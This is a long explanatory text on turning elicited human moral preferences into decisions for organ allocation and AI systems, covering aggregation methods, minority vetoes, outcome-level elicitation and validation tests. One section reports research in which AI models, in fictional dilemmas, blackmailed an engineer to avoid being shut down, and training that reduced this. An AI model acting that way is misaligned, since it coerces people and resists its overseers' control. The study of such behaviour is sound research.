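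Asking people again after giving them the facts is better than adjusting their weights for them, because it also tests whether the correction was right. It won't remove every bias, since biased people can reject good corrections. For features that nobody should use, a hospital or legislature can impose a limit openly, so that people who disagree know whom to argue with. The German commission proposed such a limit for self-driving cars.

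### Three kinds of aggregation

A designer who can't decide whether past crimes should count might try to give some weight to both views. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call this uncertainty aggregation, one of three kinds of aggregation they distinguish:

- Value aggregation combines the morally relevant facts about an option into one evaluation, as a weighted score does.
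- Choice aggregation combines several people's preferences into one decision, as an election does.
- Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across different possible situations or moral views, according to how likely each one is to be correct.

Their formula for the third kind multiplies an option's value under each view by the probability of that view and adds the results. Suppose the designer is 60% confident that crimes shouldn't count and 40% confident that they should, with the penalty of 0.8 points per conviction. Patient A's expected score is 0.6 × 3.15 + 0.4 × 1.55 = 2.51, which beats B's 1.95. If the penalty is two points per conviction, A's expected score falls to 1.55 and B wins, although the designer still thinks crimes probably shouldn't count. The calculation needs a common scale for the two moral views, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

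Value aggregation involves similar choices. Baum and Slavkovik use the example of a platform deciding whether to censor "Napalm Girl", a war photograph of a naked, injured child. Leaving it up has two points in its favor (it is historically important and in the public domain) and one against it (it shows a naked child). Censoring it has one point in its favor and one against. If the platform chooses the option with the most points in its favor, it leaves the photograph up, but if a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is allowed.

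Baum and Slavkovik conclude that designers can't avoid moral questions by handing them to the public. Someone still has to decide who has a say, how to represent their views and how to combine them. They also argue that for some decisions, people's views shouldn't be combined at all. If someone wants their own phone to block nude images, other people's views about nudity are irrelevant.

Moral disagreements need a single decision more often than disagreements about taste do. A film service can recommend a different film to each subscriber, so it seldom has to settle disagreements between them. A hospital with one kidney has to give it to one patient, even if its doctors disagree about who should get it. The difference isn't absolute, since a family choosing a film for the evening also has to agree on one.

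### Three doctors and one kidney

Suppose three doctors must agree on a model, and each doctor's weights add up to 1. Patient A has one more dependent than patient B, who has waited four years longer. The patients are otherwise identical.

| Doctor | Weight per dependent | Weight per year waiting | A's lead over B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.50 | A |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | +0.25 | A |
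| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −3.00 | B |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.75 | B |

A majority vote gives the kidney to A because two of the three doctors prefer A. A model that averages the doctors' weights gives it to B, because the average also reflects how strongly each doctor favors a patient, and the third doctor favors B by more than the other two favor A combined.

Even if stronger preferences should count for more, the size of a fitted lead doesn't reliably measure how strongly someone feels. In a Bradley–Terry model, larger weights mean more consistent answers, so averaging the raw weights gives extra influence to doctors who answer more consistently. Making each doctor's weights add up to one, as here, removes differences in overall size. The third doctor's lead is still large because the patients differ by four years of waiting and only one dependent.

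Voting case by case can produce circular preferences. If the three doctors rank three patients A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. An averaged model avoids such cycles because it gives every patient a single score. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking, respect unanimous preferences, judge each pair without regard to other options, and avoid letting one person dictate the result.

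Noothigattu and colleagues found that the two methods rarely disagreed on the Moral Machine data, but the few disagreements could all have gone against the same people.

### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton studied what averaging does when a population contains two groups and everyone within a group has the same weights. They treated each person's weights as an arrow, scaled the arrows to the same length so that nobody had extra influence, and measured disagreement as the angle between the two groups' arrows. The angle ranges from 0 degrees, where the groups agree on everything, to 180 degrees, where they disagree on everything. At 90 degrees, one group might care only about dependents and the other only about waiting time.

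If the differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction, the two groups disagree in a share of cases equal to the angle between their arrows, in degrees, divided by 180. The average arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. The share of disputes the minority wins is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

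| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

Averaging people's weights gives a minority roughly its fair share of influence when the groups nearly agree, but almost none when they deeply disagree, because opposing weights cancel out. If 70% of people want to favor patients with dependents and 30% want to do the reverse, the average still favors patients with dependents, but less strongly. A decision rule uses only the direction of the weights, so it makes the same choice as if everyone had wanted to favor those patients.

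Feffer and colleagues regard this as a fairness problem, but proportional influence isn't always the right goal. If 30% of respondents want to deny kidneys to patients of a certain religion, their view shouldn't decide 30% of the disputed cases. The result is more troubling when both groups have reasonable views, as with dependents and waiting time.

### Strategic answers

The minority does even worse if people misreport their views. Suppose the 70% majority cares only about dependents and the 30% minority cares only about waiting time. If everyone reports honestly, the average weights are 0.7 on dependents and 0.3 on waiting time, and the minority wins 26% of disputes.

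The majority can do better by pretending that a long wait counts against a patient. If its members report weights of 0.90 on dependents and −0.43 on waiting, their negative weight cancels the minority's positive one, so the average has no weight on waiting time and the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't counter this, because its members have already put their full weight on waiting.

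Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the game has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports where neither group can do better by changing its own. For a 30% minority, such an equilibrium exists if the angle between the groups is below about 155 degrees. At larger angles, one group can always gain by changing its report, so the reports never settle.

They argue informally that the groups don't need to conspire, as long as each person knows the groups' sizes and which way the average points. This seems more plausible for a hospital committee than for a national survey. One answer among a million hardly moves the average, and someone filling in kidney questions for a small payment has little reason to work out a strategy. Twenty doctors who know one another's views, and whose patients will be affected, have the knowledge and the motive to do so. The model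 also lets people report weights directly, which makes misreporting easier than in a pairwise survey, where they would have to fake dozens of choices consistently.

Other ways of combining weights fix some of these problems and make others worse.

| Method | Result for the three doctors | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights | B | Every doctor affects the result | A minority gets less than its share, and lying can pay |
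| Median of each weight | A | A single person gains nothing by lying | With two groups, the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest |
| Weights of one doctor picked at random | A with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/3 | Lying never helps, and each group gets its share on average | The result depends on luck |

Picking a person at random does best on Feffer and colleagues' criteria, but they report objections that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone who isn't picked. A single draw would apply one doctor's views to every future patient. Drawing again for each kidney would give the minority its way in about its share of cases over time, but two identical cases could have different outcomes. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting values, and recommend giving people ways to discuss their disagreements.

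### Letting groups block an option

Designers could first rule out the options that too many people, or too large a group, find unacceptable, instead of looking for the best compromise. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* calls the result collective consent. Each person ranks the options and marks which ones they accept. The method returns every option that wasn't ruled out, which could be all of them or none, and leaves the final choice for later.

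The paper gives three reasons to block an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available. Majority approval addresses only the first. To protect minorities, the researchers adapt the proportional veto, an older idea that lets a group block a share of the options equal to its share of the voters.

Suppose ten people are judging 20 allocation rules, and three of them object to one rule. Under the proportional veto, they can block it if none of the three accepts it and there are at least 15 other rules that all three prefer to it. The veto therefore protects people who share a serious objection, but not people who each dislike something different.

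This veto alone can let through rules that hardly anyone accepts. The researchers therefore propose an approval-weighted version, which makes an option easier to block when fewer people accept it. If the other seven people accept the rule, the three objectors need only 12 rules they all prefer. If five people accept it, the three objectors need nine. If fewer than half accept it, the people who don't can always block it.

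For the third reason, the researchers add a step that compares the remaining options head to head. When everyone accepts at least one option, this step removes any option that someone rejects.

They tested the methods on 60 sets of options built from kidney data and 60 built from Moral Machine data. The kidney sets used 301 people's weights on eight features, and each contained 100 possible recipients. The Moral Machine sets used weights for 137 countries and 100 possible policies. The table shows the number of sets, out of 60, in which each method let through at least one option it should have blocked.

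| Method | Unfair to a minority, kidney | Unfair to a minority, Moral Machine | Accepted by less than half, in each dataset | Not unanimous when another option was, Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 37 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Proportional veto | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Approval-weighted veto | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Approval-weighted veto with head-to-head step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last method avoided all the failures. On the kidney data, though, it left an average of barely more than one option out of 100, so it almost determined the final choice.

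The zeros for minorities in the Moral Machine column offer limited reassurance because each voter in that dataset is a whole country. A minority spread across many countries could disappear from the data before the veto could protect it. A country with 1,000 completed scenarios also gets the same weight as one with millions.

The researchers also didn't ask anyone in these two datasets what they would accept. In the kidney data, they assumed that a person accepts any patient with a score above zero. But pairwise choices can't determine where zero should be, since adding one point to every patient's score would make more patients "acceptable" without changing any of the choices. For the Moral Machine, they generated approvals either from each country's highest-scoring policies or from how often a policy agreed with the country's model on sampled dilemmas.

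The experiments therefore show how the methods behave on realistic weights, but not what people would consent to. Using the approach in a hospital would require asking people whether they could accept a given allocation rule, even if they would have preferred another. Pairwise surveys don't include that question.

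## Building learned preferences into a working system

Once a hospital has surveyed its stakeholders and combined their answers into a model of their preferences, someone has to decide how much the model will control in a working system. It could settle only the cases that medical rules leave open, or it could help allocate every organ.

Designers have tried five main routes.

| Route | What goes in | What the system does | What comes out |
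|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking ties | A score for each type of patient | Finds the plans that help the most patients, then picks the one with the highest total score | A set of transplants |
| Scoring rule | A weight for each feature | Adds up each patient's points | A ranked list of patients for each organ |
| Voting | A model of each person | Has every model rank the options, then combines the rankings | A decision for each case |
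| Optimizing a policy | A weight for each goal | Searches for a policy that achieves the goals | A policy for all cases |
| Training a language model | Written examples, principles or reasons | Adjusts the model to fit the text | An assistant that also responds to cases nobody listed |

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but isn't a match. A kidney exchange lets these pairs trade. If each donor's kidney suits the other pair's patient, both transplants can go ahead. Hospitals perform them at the same time, so no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Some trades involve three or four pairs, and others start with a donor who has no patient of their own. There are so many possible combinations that exchanges in the US, the UK and the Netherlands use algorithms to search them.

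Most exchanges already favor some transplants over others, using weights that a committee often sets ad hoc. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* used survey answers for part of this job. From the choices of 289 people, the researchers calculated a Bradley–Terry score for each of the eight patient profiles described earlier, which combine age, drinking and cancer. Their algorithm then works in two steps:

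1. Find the largest number of patients who can get a kidney, treating everyone alike.
2. Among the plans that reach this number, choose the one with the highest total score.

Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can trade with either of the others but not both. Two patients get kidneys either way, so the algorithm uses the scores to choose which of the two type B patients is left out. It always picks a plan that helps three patients over one that helps two.

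The researchers used the scores only to break ties because they had never asked anyone to compare two patients of one kind with three of another, and the scores can't be used to make that comparison. The most popular profile has a score of 1 and the next has 0.24. In this version of the model, the chance of choosing a patient is that patient's score divided by the sum of both scores, so about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. That doesn't mean saving one patient with the first profile is worth as much as saving four with the second. The ratio between the scores would be even larger if nearly everyone agreed about a trivial difference, such as three drinks a week against four.

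Even in a tie, the size of the scores can matter. Suppose one plan helps a patient with the most popular profile and a patient with the least popular, and another helps two patients with the second most popular. With the survey scores, the first plan wins by 1.003 to 0.473. The researchers also tried evenly spaced scores that kept the profiles in the same order, and with those the second plan wins by 1.998 to 1.993. But in their simulations, the two sets of scores gave very similar results.

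The researchers ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. About 61.7% of pairs found a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores, so using them hardly reduced the total number of transplants. Every profile had roughly the same chance of a match without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, healthy 30-year-olds who rarely drank found a match nearly twice as often as 70-year-old heavy drinkers who had had cancer.

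Nearly all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Other pairs usually find a match anyway. Even a rule that only breaks ties can decide whether a type O patient gets a kidney. Such a rule also can't represent the preferences of someone who would accept slightly fewer transplants to help a patient who has waited ten years.

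This was a proof of concept, and the researchers advised against using their weights in a real exchange until medical experts, patients, donors and surgeons had taken part. A follow-up from the same year, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), accounted for differences between respondents with a model that economists had developed to study car prices. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, recent research on kidney exchange has moved from asking people about patients to asking them about whole policies.

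### Scoring every patient for a lung

The United States uses elicited preferences more directly when it allocates lungs. Its system, called continuous distribution, gives every candidate a composite allocation score, which is a weighted sum of factors such as medical urgency, expected benefit from the transplant and distance from the donor. The system replaced the Lung Allocation Score, which dated from 2005.

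The US allocates donor hearts without a continuous score, sorting patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance, then by waiting time within each tier. If two patients both have the best kind of blood match, one who is 260 nautical miles from the donor ranks behind a less urgent one who is 240 miles away, because a tier boundary falls at 250 miles. In a continuous system, the extra 20 miles could lower a patient's score by a few points without moving them behind a whole group of others.

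To help set the weights for lungs, the organizers used a method called the analytic hierarchy process. Anyone could take part. Participants saw two factors, such as blood type and distance, and judged which should matter more if everything else was equal. The method turns many of these judgments into weights. For example, if someone rates urgency as three times as important as distance, and those are the only two factors, urgency gets a weight of 0.75 and distance gets 0.25.

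Which factor matters more depends on how much patients differ on each one. In the first kidney example, the respondent gave 0.4 points per dependent and 0.1 per year of waiting, so one dependent counts for more than two years of waiting but less than eight. If a question asks which factor matters more without fixing the range of each, participants have to imagine the ranges, and two people with the same values can give opposite answers.

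In early results, the new score reduced both waiting times and deaths on the waiting list, according to research cited in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation bridge to transplant*, a study of patients whom a machine keeps alive until a transplant. These gains matter because lungs remain scarce. In 2024, 3,710 people joined the list and surgeons transplanted 3,340 donor lungs, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*.

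But fewer deaths don't show that the weights match what the public wants, since a score written by experts alone might have reduced deaths as much. The effects on small groups are also hard to predict from questions about one factor at a time. In *Transplant Access, Waitlist Outcomes, and Survival Among Candidates With Lung-Liver Listing Intent*, Kadir, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) say the effects on people who need both a lung and a liver are not yet fully defined.

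### Letting models vote on food donations

A single set of weights hides disagreement between the people whose preferences it combines. WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and ten co-authors published in 2019, kept a separate model for each person. The project worked with a service that delivers donated surplus food to organizations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the service's staff each built a model of how they would allocate donations. For each donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and its ranking counted as its owner's vote.

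Noothigattu, one of the co-authors, had earlier worked on a system for self-driving cars that averaged 1.3 million models into one, because a car has only milliseconds to decide and can't hold a vote. A food service has minutes, so it can keep the models separate. One person's model can then use a threshold while another's uses plain weights, and the service can show participants how their own model voted.

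The result still depends on the voting rule. Under the Borda count, a common way to combine rankings, each model ranking three options gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. Suppose three models rank three food pantries A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Pantry B wins by seven points to A's six, although most of the models rank A first. If pantry C is closed that day and removed from the rankings, the food goes to A instead, by three votes to two, even though no model has changed how it ranks A and B.

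Voting also needs a reasonably good model of every voter. Each model takes dozens of answers from that voter, and someone has to keep the models up to date as people come and go. This is practical for a local charity but much harder for a national organ allocation system.

WeBuildAI now serves mostly as an example in research on public participation. Papers such as *Power to the People?* (2022) and *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) cite work on the food service. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm closer to local values, and that people trust such tools more when they understand how the tools use data. The paper also warns that people tire of repeated consultations that change nothing.

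### Asking about goals instead of patients

Tie-breaking scores, scoring rules and votes all determine whom the system favors in a given case. The combined effect of thousands of these decisions is hard to predict. Giving more points for urgency might prevent deaths on the waiting list, or it might send hearts to people who die soon after surgery.

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that asking people to compare patients, or the factors in a scoring rule, confuses means with ends. Picking one patient over another is a means, and people care about what the system achieves, such as fewer deaths or fairer access. On this view, stakeholders should say what they want to achieve, and a computer should work out which decisions achieve it. Asking people to compare the overall results of different policies is called outcome-level elicitation.

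The researchers applied this idea to heart transplants in the US. They settled on six goals with clinical experts. Each question showed two sets of nationwide results, and participants could choose one or say that it was too close to call. The table shows one of these questions. The last column uses participants' average weights, with each goal scaled from 0 at the bad end of its range to 1 at the good end.

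| Goal | Range | Average weight | Option A | Option B | Effect on B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5–22 | 0.37 | 9.7 | 10.4 | +0.015 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 53.5% | 67.4% | +0.078 |
| Transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 77.1% | 75.2% | −0.004 |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 62.6% | 57.2% | −0.008 |
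| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 20–80% | 0.10 | 26.0% | 26.8% | +0.001 |
| Miles traveled per heart | 0–1,000 | 0.04 | 854 | 805 | +0.002 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | | +0.084 |

Option B wins mainly because fewer people die waiting for a transplant. The screen also showed the percentages as numbers of people, so participants could see that B meant 692 fewer deaths a year but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities.

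### Finding the weights in 40 questions

The method assumes that each person's utility is linear in the six goals. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary, because if we know only that people prefer to do better on each goal, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

Their algorithm has two phases. The first keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far and chooses each question to cut through the middle of the remaining possibilities. This extends the idea of halving the range for the value of a dependent to six weights at once. This phase makes fast progress at first but can then stall, so the researchers end it after 30 questions.

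The second phase starts with a list of millions of hypothetical outcomes. The researchers scale these so that the squares of each one's six scores add up to one, because a person's favorite among the scaled outcomes reveals their weights. With only two goals, for example, someone whose favorite outcome scores 0.6 on survival and 0.8 on fairness must weight them 3 to 4. The algorithm samples some outcomes from the list and has the person make enough comparisons to rank them. It then removes every outcome that these answers and the earlier ones rule out as the favorite, and repeats this until only a few are left.

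This procedure will end close to the person's true weights if they answer without errors and their utility is linear. In simulations, precise results took up to about 50 questions with the first phase alone and over 100 with the second alone, but combining them took fewer than either. Another algorithm was about as quick, but the combined method's error was 30% smaller when the simulated answers were noisy.

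Real participants needed 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. The researchers recruited them from academic communities, and 26 finished while 22 gave up. More than half of the 26 had doctorates, and 15 lived in the northeastern US. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that 26 is comparable to the number of large US heart transplant centers, but the participants weren't representatives of those centers or a sample of patients or the public. They also disagreed a lot. The weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people cared about this goal far more than the rest. The researchers averaged everyone's weights.

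Weights learned from hypothetical outcomes still apply if medicine improves and new policies become possible, which is an advantage over using a fixed list of policies like the 25 in the COVID-19 study. But people spend some of their effort on trade-offs that no real policy would force them to make.

### Could a language model predict the answers better?

Half of the participants explained at least one of their choices in writing. A linear formula can't use these explanations, so the researchers gave them to three language models along with each participant's earlier answers. The models then predicted how each participant would answer ten new questions.

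| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Linear utility | 82.3% |
| Best language model, answers and explanations only | 73.1% |
| Best language model, also shown the linear prediction | 79.2% |
| Linear utility for clear cases, language model for close ones | 77.7% |

None of the language models beat the linear utility, even when they could see its prediction. But 13 people answered only ten questions each, so the difference between 82.3% and 79.2% is just four predictions out of 130. At least two of the three models were also small. The results support using linear weights for these six goals, where participants saw only numbers. They are weaker evidence for using them on moral questions that depend on the details of a person's situation.

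### What 0.95 of the best possible result means

The final step was to find a policy that reflects the averaged weights. The researchers used real US data on donors and patients from January to March 2019 to calculate the best allocation given advance knowledge of which hearts and patients would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge. When a heart becomes available, the policy scores each compatible patient by predicted life years gained plus a correction from the network, which reflects the other goals.

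They tested it in a simulation of the rest of 2019, comparing it with current policy and with a simple policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

| Result | Current policy | Most life years first | Optimized policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
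| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles traveled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The bottom row divides each policy's utility by the utility of perfect foresight, which no real policy can have. The optimized policy gets 0.441 ÷ 0.466, or 0.95, so better predictions could add little by this measure. The current policy gets 0.66 and does better than the optimized policy on only one goal, the distance that hearts travel.

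The policy based only on life years reaches 0.92 without a survey, so most of the improvement from 0.66 to 0.95 doesn't come from eliciting preferences. The survey adds the remaining 0.03, mainly through more transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities, and that gain matters to those patients.

The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. With the ranges in the earlier table, a policy gets no credit for its first five life years per heart or its first 50 percentage points of survival. Moving these starting points adds the same amount to every policy, so it doesn't change anyone's preferences. If each goal started at zero and every extra year or percentage point kept its value, current policy would score about 0.84 and the optimized policy 0.97. The optimized policy would still be better, but current policy would no longer appear to waste a third of what is possible.

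About nine-tenths of the optimized policy's gain over current policy comes from life years, which have to be estimated because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. The simulation relies on statistical predictions for this, and the policy uses predicted life years to choose patients. If a patient's predicted life years are too high, that patient is more likely to get a heart, and the simulation also credits the policy with too many life years. The researchers fitted the prediction models to records from 1987 to 2022, which include the test period, so the test wasn't entirely on new data.

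Survival without a transplant had the second-largest weight but hardly differed between policies, so it had almost no effect on the comparison. A goal can matter a great deal to people and still not help choose between policies if no available policy can change it much.

### What questions about outcomes leave out

Outcome-level questions avoid some problems with comparing patients. They let someone who wants harm spread fairly across groups see how each group fares, while a question about two patients may not reveal that priority at all. Outcome-level questions also prevent respondents from penalizing a patient for drinking or past crimes, unless the designer makes that a goal.

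But a linear utility always scores more of a good thing higher. In the earlier example with ten kidneys, the respondent wanted the north and south to lose five times each. A linear score based on the north's losses can favor zero or ten, but never five. The designer could fix this by adding the gap between the regions as a goal. The heart study has no such goal, so its utility keeps rising with the transplant rate for disadvantaged communities even after that rate passes everyone else's.

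Some people also care about how a policy reaches its results. Two policies could produce the same six numbers, even if one treats similar patients alike and the other uses a patient's postcode to decide. Someone who thinks the second policy is wrong cannot express that by comparing results. Their belief that certain reasons should never count against a patient would have to enter as a limit on which policies the computer may consider.

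The optimized policy is also hard to explain to a patient. With a scoring rule, a doctor can tell a patient how many points they lost for distance. In the optimized policy, part of the score comes from a neural network that learned to imitate decisions made with perfect foresight. Stakeholders approved the policy's goals, but nobody asked them whether they accept this way of choosing between two people.

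### Training a language model on values

The other routes all work with a fixed list of features or goals. No list could cover every request a chatbot gets, so its developer has to train it on some examples and hope that it generalizes, meaning that it also behaves well in cases it wasn't trained on. The most detailed recent evidence on generalization comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

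Anthropic had found that AI models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of training to stop this. They started with thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. They also tried material in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The table shows how often an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on a set of test dilemmas after each kind of training.

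| Training material | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, AI also reasons about ethics | About 3% |
| A larger set of those | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as the larger set of dilemmas but used about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also generalized better. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in the test can be risky because the test stops detecting a problem that is still there.

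They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow) and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories explain why the characters act as they do. Together, these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through further training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than showing the behavior alone. The experiments support this but don't isolate the effect of reasons. The researchers got transcripts with more ethical reasoning by telling the AI to be open, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so those transcripts may also have conveyed different values. Quality mattered too, with misbehavior at 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote its advice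 to fit the constitution.

Other evidence on generalization is mixed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote this seven months later, so the better methods hadn't solved the problem. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to fix ten known failures, such as deception. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and on larger models. However, good tests already existed for those failures, and there are usually none for a public's moral views.

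Removing unwanted examples from training data doesn't reliably remove the behavior they show. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied models trained on another model's responses. Dropping certain prompts didn't remove a tendency to blackmail, but having a different model answer those prompts did. So a designer who deletes every answer that penalizes people for past crimes can't assume the trained system will ignore those crimes.

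All of these studies trained models on behavior that researchers or companies had chosen. Anthropic, for example, wrote Claude's constitution rather than eliciting it from the public. The results show how well a model can learn values from text, but they don't test how well it can learn the values of a population. The closest the kidney research comes to testing this is the GPT-2 model that Keswani and colleagues trained on people's choices, which they used only to predict more choices of the same kind.

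If the pattern holds for elicited preferences, a file of kidney choices would be poor training material on its own, because it consists of cases like the test with no reasons attached. People's explanations, or the values cards from the moral graph study, would be closer to what worked for Anthropic. But a constitution presents one position that its authors have tried to make consistent, while survey respondents disagree about whether drinking or dependents should count at all. A model trained on everyone's reasons might learn to argue for whichever side a question suggests. To avoid that, the designer would have to settle the disagreement before training, or train the model to recognize it and leave the decision to someone else.

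## Testing whether such a system would work

However the system is built, a feasibility test can show whether it follows its stakeholders' views under realistic conditions and whether they accept the result. The test can't show that the system decides correctly, because there is no agreed right answer about who should get a kidney.

A developer can start with the cheapest tests, so that a system that fails early never affects a patient.

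| Test | What the developer compares | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out answers | Predictions with answers not used for fitting | Whether the person would answer the same way next year |
| Delay | Predictions with answers from months later | Whether the model works for anyone else |
| New people and cases | Predictions with answers from other groups, or about unusual patients | Whether anyone endorses the model's rules |
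| Participants' check | The model's rules with what people say they meant | Whether the software follows those rules |
| Finished system | Its decisions with those the approved rules imply | Whether it works in a hospital |
| Supervised trial | Its results with current practice | Rare harms |

### Predicting answers the model hasn't seen

In the first test, the developer holds back some of a person's answers, fits the model to the rest and counts how many of the held-back answers it predicts. Even a perfect model would score below 100%, because people contradict themselves. In Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, people gave their usual answer to hard pairs about 86% of the time. A model that always makes the same prediction for a given pair can't do better than 86% there. For easy pairs, the limit is about 99%. If half the test cases are hard and half are easy, the ceiling is 0.5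 × 86 + 0.5 × 99 = 92.5%. (The true ceiling is probably a little lower, since stability scores are too generous when people see each pair only a few times.)

An average can hide where the errors are. Suppose that only a fifth of the test cases are hard.

| Model | Easy cases (80%) | Hard cases (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random on hard cases | 99% | 50% | 89.2% |
| Has learned the person's trade-offs | 92% | 82% | 90.0% |
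| Best possible | 99% | 86% | 96.4% |

The first two averages are almost the same, but the first model is useless in the disputed cases, where a hospital most needs to know what its stakeholders think.

Easy cases are also a poor test of whether a model has learned anything about a particular person. The next table compares the best possible personal model with a rule that always predicts the more popular patient, using the pairs from the same experiment.

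| Pair | Always predict the popular patient | Best possible personal model |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| First hard pair | 63% | 86% |
| Second hard pair | 53% | 86% |
| Third hard pair | 72% | 88% |

A personal model can't improve on popularity for the easy pairs. On the first hard pair, a score of 70% would close less than a third of the gap between 63% and 86%. A developer should therefore report results on hard cases separately, along with both benchmarks.

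Some researchers compare a model's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers, but a good model can exceed that rate. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will match their own earlier answer only about 76% of the time, whereas a model that always predicts their usual answer will be right 86% of the time.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used this benchmark for non-moral questions. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model predict their answers to a social survey. Given the interviews and other survey answers, the model was right 72.8% of the time, while people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 92%. Always guessing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge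 of the individual, was right 59.3% of the time, giving a ratio of 75%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives a ratio of about 88% for another project, which had more than 500 answers from each person. That ratio should also be compared with the ratio for always guessing the most common answer.

Park and colleagues also had people play games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews and survey answers didn't help predict what people did in these games. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic information alone. These games are closer to moral choices than most survey questions are, so success at predicting opinions is weak evidence that a method can predict moral choices.

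### Later answers, other people and unusual patients

The next test is to question the same people again after a longer interval, because a hospital might use a model for years. The kidney studies lasted about two weeks, and even then Keswani and colleagues found that errors rose with time for the least stable respondents.

A fall in accuracy after six months could mean that people's views have changed or that they are answering less carefully. To tell the two apart, the developer can fit a new model to half of the later answers and test it on the other half. If accuracy recovers, people's views have probably changed. If it stays low, their answers have probably become noisier, and updating the model won't help much.

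The developer also has to keep near-copies of a question together, either in the fitting data or in the test data. If a person compared patients A and B in one session and the same two patients in reverse order in another, both answers belong in the same set. Otherwise the model can score well by repeating an answer it was fitted to.

A model that predicts the public's answers may fail to predict doctors'. In their interview study, Keswani and colleagues cite earlier research in which kidney specialists seemed to put patients' health first and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers. Patients and transplant recipients in other studies thought both medical and demographic features mattered. A developer could fit a model to each group and test it on the others. A well-built model could still do poorly on another group's answers, and the hospital would then have to choose whose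 views to follow.

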